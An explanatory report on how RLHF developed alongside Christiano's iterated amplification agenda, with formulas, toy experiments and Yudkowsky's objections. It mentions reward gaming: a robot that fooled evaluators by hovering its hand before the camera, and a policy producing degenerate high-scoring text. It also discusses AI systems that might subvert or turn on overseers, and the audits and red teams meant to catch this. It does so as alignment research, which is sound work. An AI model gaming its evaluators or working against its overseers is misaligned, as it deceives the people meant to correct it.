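# How RLHF separated from iterated amplification, and what its success shows about the theory

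## How RLHF works and why its designers expected it to reach a limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People compare the system's outputs and pick the better one, a neural network learns to predict their picks, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, including GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still treats it as the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

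Some of the people who built RLHF planned to go beyond it. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was working toward iterated amplification. In this scheme, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model then trains to match their joint answer. If the theory holds, repeating the cycle should produce a training signal for tasks that the person could neither do nor judge alone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied RLHF to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and described learning from direct human preferences as a step toward methods of this kind.

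RLHF became a standard part of AI products, but the steps meant to follow it did not. As late as October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a frontier AI lab using "scalable oversight" protocols, which include amplification, in production. This history could be read as refuting the theory, since RLHF worked and nobody needed amplification. Or RLHF may not yet have been used on the tasks amplification was designed for. Choosing between these readings requires a fairly precise understanding of what RLHF does.

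### Policy, reward model, overseer

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that get higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensors, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well on the formula but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted.

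Reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so paying someone to watch all of it and assign rewards would be too expensive. RLHF instead has people judge a small sample, trains a network to predict their judgments, and uses the network's predictions as rewards for the rest.

The *policy* is the model being trained. For a chatbot, this is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *reward model* is the network that predicts people's verdicts. The *overseer* supplies those verdicts. In 2017 the overseer was usually a contractor comparing two short video clips, but it can also be a person with AI assistance or an AI alone.

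### From comparisons to a reward

On a language model, one round of RLHF runs like this:

1. Draw a prompt from a dataset and have the policy generate two or more responses.
2. Show the responses to the overseer and record which one they prefer.
3. Adjust the reward model until its scores predict the recorded preferences.
4. Train the policy to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

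The round then repeats with new responses, because the policy's output has changed and the old comparisons cover it less well. Christiano and colleagues ran the steps simultaneously. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining. They started from a policy already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

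Ziegler and colleagues tried having labellers score samples out of ten instead of comparing them. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing samples. Asking which sample was better worked well enough.

Getting from picks to a numerical reward takes an assumption about how people choose. RLHF borrows one from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a model for estimating scores from pairwise preferences:

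$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$ is the predicted probability that the overseer prefers the first response. (In the 2017 version the overseer compared clips one or two seconds long, and the score of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step within it.)

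Suppose the reward model scores the first response at 1 and the second at 0. The formula gives $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 2.718/3.718$, or about a 73% chance that the overseer will pick the first response. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and rises to about 95% when the first is 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the probability of winning.

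Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded picks as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,\mu)\in D} \Big[\mu(1)\log P(y_1 \succ y_2) + \mu(2)\log P(y_2 \succ y_1)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of all recorded comparisons, and $\mu$ encodes the overseer's verdict. If the overseer picked the first response, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$. These values are swapped if they picked the second, and both are one half for a tie. Logarithms are natural. In the example, if the overseer picks the first response, as predicted, the comparison adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If they pick the second, it adds $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. Training then raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, and this adjustment is nearly three times as strong if the overseer picks the second response.

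The loss can account for disagreement between overseers. If 73% of a large group prefer one response and 27% prefer another, the loss for that pair is lowest when the first response scores almost exactly 1 point higher. The difference between two responses' rewards in RLHF therefore represents the log odds that an overseer prefers one to the other.

### The penalty for drift

The policy could now train on $r$ alone, and in 2017 it did. For language models Ziegler and colleagues used a modified reward, adapting earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

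$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The policy is trained to maximise $R$. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from that model. If both models give a response the same probability, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x)$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their experiments on summarising news articles, the penalty lowers that response's score by about 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is usually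 called the "KL penalty".

One can solve for the policy that this reward favours:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If two responses were equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0, their odds become 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. Choosing $\beta$ is in effect deciding how far to rely on the reward model.

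The reward model learned from responses similar to the starting model's, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations and may be unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for cheerful text without penalising it for moving away from the starting model, it ended up writing strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries and heavy optimisation made them worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

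Fresh comparisons and the KL penalty both guard against a reward model that mispredicts the overseers' judgments, but they don't correct mistakes in those judgments.

### Approval and quality

The loss function uses an overseer's judgments of which response is better, and has no term for whether a response is true, safe or useful. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". Direct preference optimisation, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists as a standard alternative for open-weight models, drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It still depends on an overseer to judge the pairs.

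The 2017 algorithm allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the example's probability from 0.73 to 0.71. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but an error that most people make in the same direction does not. It looks the same as a preference in the data, so the policy trains toward it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced RLHF, says the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". It gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to evaluators to be grasping. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

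How much this matters depends on the task. In the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, a labeller compares two summaries of a Reddit post, each shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The labeller can see everything needed to judge them, and can reread the post if a detail seems invented. Labellers still make mistakes, but more care or better instructions would prevent many of them.

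*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of training an AI to compare two designs for a public transit system. RLHF could still be applied to this task. A rater could choose between two proposals, the reward model could be trained on those choices, and the policy could learn to write proposals that raters prefer. But it would be learning which designs look good to a person who can't reliably tell whether the trains will be full or the project will stay within budget. The alternative is to train on how real transit systems turn out, but each data point would then take ten years to arrive, and Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 64,000 comparisons for summaries alone.

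The amplification paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can't perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's performance. Its other examples are economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. The evaluation-limit claim is that unaided human judgement becomes an inadequate training signal as tasks get harder. In 2018 this claim rested mostly on thought experiments like the transit system. The robot hand was a real but mild instance, which adding some white lines could fix. The claim also doesn't specify where the limit lies. Judging a task is often much easier than doing it, as when someone who can't program a backflip recognises one, so human feedback might improve a system a great deal before the overseer can no longer judge its work.

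### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, and it had a narrower meaning there than it usually does now. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot whose owners care about roughly how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so in practice the robot trains on substitutes that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can then score well by sweeping dirt under the rug. People in this example are fully able to judge the robot's work, but they can't do it often.

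One remedy that Amodei and colleagues list is to train a model to predict the verdict that is hard to obtain, and to use its predictions wherever that verdict is missing. RLHF's reward model, which came a year later, does this. RLHF is therefore a method of scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, and a good one, because people in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

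Later writers on scalable oversight emphasized the difficulty of evaluation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* pairs the 2016 definition with one that Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave in 2022, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses the term for both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. This report also uses the broad sense, in which scalable oversight covers any method for supplying a good training signal on tasks that are too expensive or too hard for unaided people to judge. But success in reducing the cost of evaluation is no evidence of success on tasks that are hard to judge, because a reward model lets developers get more training signal from each human judgment without improving the judgments themselves.

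RLHF's developers acknowledged this limit while they were improving the method. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate it, citing the amplification paper. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes amplification as building on the human-feedback work. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to combine the two methods. The person and copies of the model would together act as the overseer, a reward model would learn from their joint judgement, and the policy would train against that reward model much as it does in RLHF.

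## The amplification theory, 2015 to 2018

Iterated amplification grew out of an earlier idea of Christiano's, which had a built-in limit. In posts from around 2015, he described an AI, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* contrasts this with an AI that pursues a goal of its own. A capable AI given the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction, whereas if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur just behaves carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice.

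RLHF's reward model does roughly what Arthur does when he estimates a rating, except that it predicts quick judgments instead of considered ones. Both are limited by the human's judgment. Arthur acts only on what looks good to Hugh, so his decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. In chess, he would choose moves Hugh thinks are good and pass over better ones that Hugh doesn't understand. Christiano proposed making Hugh more capable as Arthur improves. Hugh could have more time, better computers and a staff of assistants. Arthur could be one of those assistants, or could oversee his own successor.

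*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* keeps approval direction but rejects amplification as a dead end. It points out that an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans that involve concepts its overseer has never heard of, so neither the overseer nor a learned imitation of the overseer can rate them. Amplification is supposed to produce an overseer who can rate such plans.

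### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano described the ideal overseer. He imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

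Nobody could run HCH with real people. If each person asks ten questions and delegation goes five levels deep, a single answer takes 111,111 people.

That October he proposed approaching it in stages through what he called capability amplification, which uses many calls to a weak system to make a better, slower one. His example was the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The weak system can't make this comparison, but it can answer smaller questions. A person using it can ask how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble.

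Write $H$ for the person, $X_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ for the person working with several copies of that model. If training could reproduce the amplified system perfectly, each round would give

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

The process starts with an untrained model, $X_0$. $X_1$ then matches a person working alone, $X_2$ matches a person who can consult people working alone, and each further round adds a layer to the tree, with HCH as the limit. Distillation, the training step, keeps the computation manageable because one call to the new model replaces the whole tree beneath it.

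In 2016, Christiano didn't think amplification was a promising project for machine learning researchers. He considered it less tractable than his other research problems and better suited to people with a philosophical focus. Two years later, he and his OpenAI colleagues Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried it on neural networks.

### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues used two networks. $X$ answers questions. $H'$ learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers. Like RLHF's reward model, it saves on human input. Four processes run in parallel:

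1. Draw a question $Q$. $H$ asks a subquestion $Q_1$, $X$ answers it with $A_1$, and this repeats $k$ times before $H$ gives a final answer $A$. Save the transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. Train $H'$ on these transcripts to predict the subquestions and final answers that $H$ chose.
3. Draw many more questions and answer them with $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, in which $H'$ directs the copies of $X$. Save each question with its answer.
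4. Train $X$ on these pairs to produce the answer directly from the question.

At first $X$ answers at random, but $H$ can answer some easy questions without $X$'s help, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then use $X$'s answers to help answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns those answers too. $H'$ has to train throughout, because the answers it gets from $X$ keep changing.

$X$ learns to reproduce only the final answer, not the decomposition, so it may reach that answer by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But it also means that a sensible decomposition doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning inside $X$.

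The standard for a good answer comes from how $H$ puts the pieces together, not from an external score. In Expert Iteration, a similar method for training game-playing programs, the winner of each game can provide such a score. For the two transit designs, a person might ask copies of $X$ to compare costs, usefulness and risks. The question about cost might split further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Somebody then has to decide how much disruption to accept for a cheaper line, and $X$ is supposed to learn that value judgement as well as how to estimate costs.

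### Raising a permutation to a power

The simplest of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments used a permutation, a rule $\sigma$ that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range and never sends two to the same place. $\sigma^{13}(x)$ is the result of applying the rule 13 times, starting from $x$. $X$ receives the whole rule as a list of 64 facts. $H$ and $H'$ can only look up where $\sigma$ sends one number at a time, and the answer they get is always correct.

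$H$ breaks up large powers like this:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

For an exponent of 13, $k$ is 6:

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(x)))$$

Say $x$ is 5. $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(5)$ and gets, for instance, 22. $H$ asks for $\sigma^6(22)$ and gets 40. $H$ then looks up $\sigma(40)$, which is 9, and returns that. $X$ then trains to answer 9 directly when asked for $\sigma^{13}(5)$.

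This only works if $X$ is already good at sixth powers. $X$ learns exponents 2 and 3 first, because $H$ can answer those questions with lookups alone. $H$ can then use $X$ to answer questions with exponents from 4 to 7. Once $X$ has learned from those answers, $H$ can move on to 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63 in the same way. After that, $X$ can answer a question about $\sigma^{63}$ in one call, which would take 63 lookups without it.

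### Results on five toy tasks

| Task | Question | How $H$ breaks it up | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is $x$ after $k$ applications of $\sigma$? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, given definitions such as $x := f(y,z)$? | Evaluate $y$ and $z$, then look up $f(y,z)$ | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all six-bit strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
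| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing $x$? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $s$ to $t$ in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

$H$ was a hand-written program in all five tasks. OpenAI said that using a real human would introduce complications, and that it planned to use one later.

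Christiano and colleagues compared the result with an identical network trained on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to $H$, while the network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of those answers.

This does save time, but only the expert's. Amplification also trained $X$ on an enormous number of examples, which it generated itself. And a short program is about the easiest expert for a network to imitate, because it behaves consistently and always phrases a given subquestion the same way. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more queries and thought that modelling a real $H$ might take a high-quality language model.

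They acknowledged a larger gap, writing that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a network could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. They had also chosen training questions that covered every subquestion $H$ might ask, whereas for a task like transit planning, a developer would have to work out the likely subquestions.

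### Five claims, mostly untested

The case for iterated amplification depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The 2018 experiments mainly tested whether a network can learn to match the amplified system's answers.

That is part of the distillation assumption, which says that a model can learn to match the amplified system without accumulating serious errors or acquiring unwanted aims. The toy experiments gave good results on errors, but those results won't necessarily generalise. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers. More generally, no model can always compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one. They suggest falling back on the slower amplified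 system when the fast model is unreliable. The experiments provide no evidence about unwanted aims, because researchers have no useful way to look for them in a small network that computes distances in a graph.

The decomposition assumption is that a human coordinating copies of a model can keep outperforming a single copy on real tasks, round after round. Christiano and colleagues call a version of this their key assumption. The experiments did not test it, because they used tasks with known recursive solutions. OpenAI wrote that a person would need to be able to split a task into clear parts and do the smallest parts unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts would be judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. Both this example and the transit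 example sound plausible, but in 2018 they were only illustrations, and tests with people on real tasks were just beginning.

The reason for wanting amplification is the evaluation-limit claim that tasks eventually become too hard for people to judge without help. The toy tasks couldn't test this claim because the researchers could compute every correct answer. If the claim is false, amplification could work perfectly and still be unnecessary.

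The cheap-feedback assumption is that an affordable amount of human judgement is enough to train a large network toward a goal. RLHF depends on this assumption as much as amplification does. Results from a few thousand queries to a program are mildly encouraging, but a program's answers aren't human judgements.

Finally, the competitiveness assumption is that the whole procedure yields systems about as capable and cheap as less safe alternatives. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) explains that otherwise competitive pressure could lead developers to build the unsafe alternatives anyway. Christiano reviewed part of that explainer, and in his comments he set the bar at models "competitive with the best AI people are making anywhere". Needing twice the computation on toy problems is a decent start, but that result compared amplification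 with a network that was given the correct answers. In practice, amplification would have to compete with whatever other developers were using to train large models.

As early as 2016, Christiano himself guessed that a version of HCH built by predicting what a person would say probably couldn't match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm. He thought a version trained by reinforcement learning to earn the approval of a person with AI help probably could. In his comments on the 2020 explainer, he also named maximising the overseer's approval as his preferred form of distillation. The version he thought most likely to be competitive was therefore close to RLHF with a better overseer. The 2018 experiments trained $X$ purely by imitation, so they didn't try this version.

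### Is any help enough?

Christiano and colleagues require only that additional copies help "at all" in the amplification step, even if they work together inefficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries of a human workplace.

Their shortest-path task shows how this can work. To find the first vertex on a route, $H$ asks $X$ for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both are valid, $H$ keeps whichever $X$ rates as closer to the destination. Even if $X$ estimates distances only roughly, this gives slightly better suggestions than $X$ would make alone, and training on them improves $X$ a little.

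Even if the copies help in every round, $X$ may not be able to improve without limit. If each round makes the model 10% better than it was, it will be more than ten times as good after 25 rounds. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each round, the model will never get more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

Distillation makes the requirement stricter. If amplification raises a model's ability by $a$ and distillation loses $d$ of it, a round helps only when $a$ is greater than $d$. If the gains shrink toward zero, they will eventually fall below any fixed loss, and progress will stop.

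Christiano had been thinking about such limits since 2016. He called a level of ability "reachable" if a chain of amplifications leads to it, and he called a boundary that no amplification can cross an "obstruction". In one of his examples, a person's brain contains an arbitrary function, and the only way to evaluate it is to read the person a string of bits at one per second. If everyone in the tree has $N$ seconds, they can't evaluate the function on a string of $N+1$ bits, however many of them there are. The example is artificial, and Christiano thought the obstruction would matter if the bits contained knowledge about how to act effectively, but not if they were just random, because a rival system with that knowledge could win.

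In his other example, a team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps nobody can understand the theory in a day, in which case the team has to understand it collectively even though no member does. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

In support of their key assumption, Christiano and colleagues note that human organisations often outperform individuals. But organisations usually include at least a few people who have spent years learning the subject, so they are better evidence that dividing up work helps than that it can replace expert understanding.

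### How errors compound

In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that $X$ was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each band of exponents than $X$ was on the band below, because it needed several of $X$'s answers to be right at once.

The losses were small there, but they could grow quickly. Suppose every answer depends on two calls to the previous model, both of which must be right, and each round of training adds a new, independent 1% chance of error. If $a_n$ is the accuracy after round $n$, then

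$$a_1 = 0.99, \qquad a_{n+1} = 0.99\,a_n^2$$

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 73% |

Permutation powering has five bands of exponents, so five rounds isn't many. After seven, accuracy is down to 28%. Accuracy after $n$ rounds is $a_n = 0.99^{2^n-1}$, where the exponent counts the places in the tree where an error could occur. To keep 90% accuracy after five rounds, each round would have to add no more than about 0.34% new error.

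Errors may matter less in real tasks. A planner who gets one bad cost estimate out of twenty can still pick the better transit system. But the example includes only honest mistakes. Christiano worried more about a small chance that one part of the system would act against the user, since that part could then mislead everything above it.

In 2016 he proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time and the working copies can recognise a good answer, the group fails only when at least two copies do, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With a vote on every subquestion, accuracy in the example would level off at about 98.9% instead of collapsing. Voting would take six calls per answer instead of two.

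Voting relies on the copies making independent mistakes, but three copies of the same network are likely to make the same mistake on the same question. Christiano agreed with a commenter that the method doesn't work for identical agents. Voting also gets harder when a question has many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't agree on one, there may be no way to single out the bad one.

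Training on a reward makes an overseer's occasional failures somewhat less harmful. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy trained on that reward should still avoid very bad actions. A policy trained to imitate the overseer would learn to reproduce the failures. This is another reason Christiano's preferred version looked more like RLHF than the 2018 experiments did.

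Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, covers several further proposals:

- Security amplification would reduce the number of inputs that can make the combined system misbehave.
- Red teams would search for situations that tempt the distilled model to work against its overseer, and training would then discourage this.
- The amplified overseer would audit a random sample of the model's actions in depth and penalise subversion heavily. It should be able to do this because it is more capable than the model it is training.
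- The model would aim to be "corrigible", which here means cautious about whether it is really helping and ready to check with its overseer when unsure. This is meant to keep instructions from becoming distorted as they pass down through a hundred layers of delegation.

Christiano had written code for the voting scheme, but much of the rest consisted of unsolved problems. For example, an audit only works if the model can explain its reasoning in a way the overseer can follow, and Zhu describes getting models to do this as a major open problem that Christiano was focusing on at the time.

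### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, seven months before OpenAI announced the experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a long critique of the plan, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky was excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use, but he didn't believe any version of the plan could have all its parts working at the same time.

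Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitation. If an AI could imitate a trustworthy person exactly, its output would have that person's properties and no others. Training on results doesn't guarantee this. Anyone can run a program to check that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. But he argued that exactly imitating a person requires a system more capable than the person, which would already be dangerous. An inexact imitation might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy.

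Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He said he was relying instead on an overseer smarter than the model, with some insight into how the model works, and on techniques for preventing rare but disastrous failures. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either turned out to be impossible.

Language models have since weakened Yudkowsky's argument about imitation. After GPT-3, Christiano argued that AI systems were on course to become inexact imitations of people that do useful work and broadly share human common sense about what people should do. He thought this would probably happen well before they became dangerous. He also thought these qualities would likely survive when many copies worked together, but said this was less clear.

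They also discussed how much the plan would slow a system down. Yudkowsky remembered an earlier version in which a million predictors check one another, making the system a million times slower. He could imagine accepting a system about 20 times slower. Christiano had become pessimistic about that version, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. By Christiano's standard, the amplified system can be slow during training, but the finished model has to run nearly as fast as its rivals.

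Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. A large enough tree of helpers could be a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", full of decent people who each work for a day and never see what the whole is doing, so their decency can't guide its plan. Zhu's FAQ gives an example of how this might go wrong. One group of agents, asked to increase YouTube's revenue, proposes increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, counts each one three times.

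Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents can end up pursuing something bad, but he thought this required some specific process that optimises for the wrong thing. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without introducing one. This answer is reasonable, but it requires more of decomposition than the 2018 paper does. The copies have to be more capable together than alone, without achieving this by, for example, searching through millions of plans for whichever one their overseer happens to approve of.

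Yudkowsky imagined agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of a day, when their time runs out. He asked whether a long relay of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He didn't see how they could, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that encoded the understanding of calculus they lacked. In that case, their good intentions would have no influence on the result. This problem closely resembles Christiano's own puzzle about the relativity textbook.

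Christiano thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than this. He saw the disagreement as being about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and said the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he hoped to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

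## Why human feedback was built first, 2015 to 2020

Before researchers could test amplification with real people on realistic tasks, they had to train a large neural network on human judgments at an affordable price. Nobody had shown this was possible until 2017. Christiano later gave this as a main reason for working on RLHF before amplification.

Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that since 2015 he has thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because an AI that behaved well in training might later turn on its overseers too quickly for them to react. Amplification was one of the remedies he had in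 mind.

Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 weren't interested in these problems, because they expected the basic strategy to fail for a more mundane reason. They thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, and many alignment researchers agreed. Christiano couldn't skip straight to amplification, because it and the other advanced schemes all "involve learning from expensive feedback". Getting RLHF to work would show the sceptics that training on human evaluations was practical, and would provide a component the later schemes needed.

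He also thought building RLHF would help set research priorities. In his view, a lot of alignment research mattered only if RLHF needed hopelessly large amounts of feedback. Building it would show whether it did, or whether researchers should worry more about how it could fail when feedback was plentiful.

Christiano published this account in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, in reply to critics who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. He had an obvious interest in presenting RLHF as a step toward something else, so it's worth checking his account against what he and his colleagues wrote while they were doing the work.

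### Older ways of learning from people

TIME describes Christiano as one of RLHF's principal architects. He also had plenty of predecessors, and their work owed nothing to amplification.

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and gives it feedback as it acts. The agent learns to predict this feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted rating, much like Christiano's imaginary Arthur. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that the user has to work out which individual actions will lead to good results later, and that this limits how inventive the agent can be.

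The 2017 RLHF paper by Christiano and colleagues follows "the same basic approach" as work by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag from 2012 and 2014, which learned a reward function from people's comparisons and then optimised it. Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs, used continuous tasks with only four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a simple function of features a programmer had chosen in advance. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and asked people to compare short clips instead. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Their way of asking about pairs of clips closely followed a 2012 method by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested it only on simulated feedback.

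RLHF on text had its own precursors. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to "learning to rank", a technique for ordering search results that sometimes treats users' clicks as a sign of what they prefer. In 2019, while OpenAI was finishing its first RLHF paper on language, Florian Böhm and colleagues separately trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries.

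DeepMind was involved from the start. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, worked there, and DeepMind later developed its own plan for extending the method. RLHF would therefore very probably have reached language models even if nobody had thought of amplification. Christiano wrote in 2023 that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would have done it. Amplification helps explain why his group built RLHF when they did and what they hoped to do next.

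### Games and simulated robots

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered demonstrating the idea with simulated feedback, where a program makes the comparisons. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more compelling.

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a score, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure its progress. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The system trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which they disagreed most. This was meant to reduce the number of questions needed, but on some tasks random pairs worked better.

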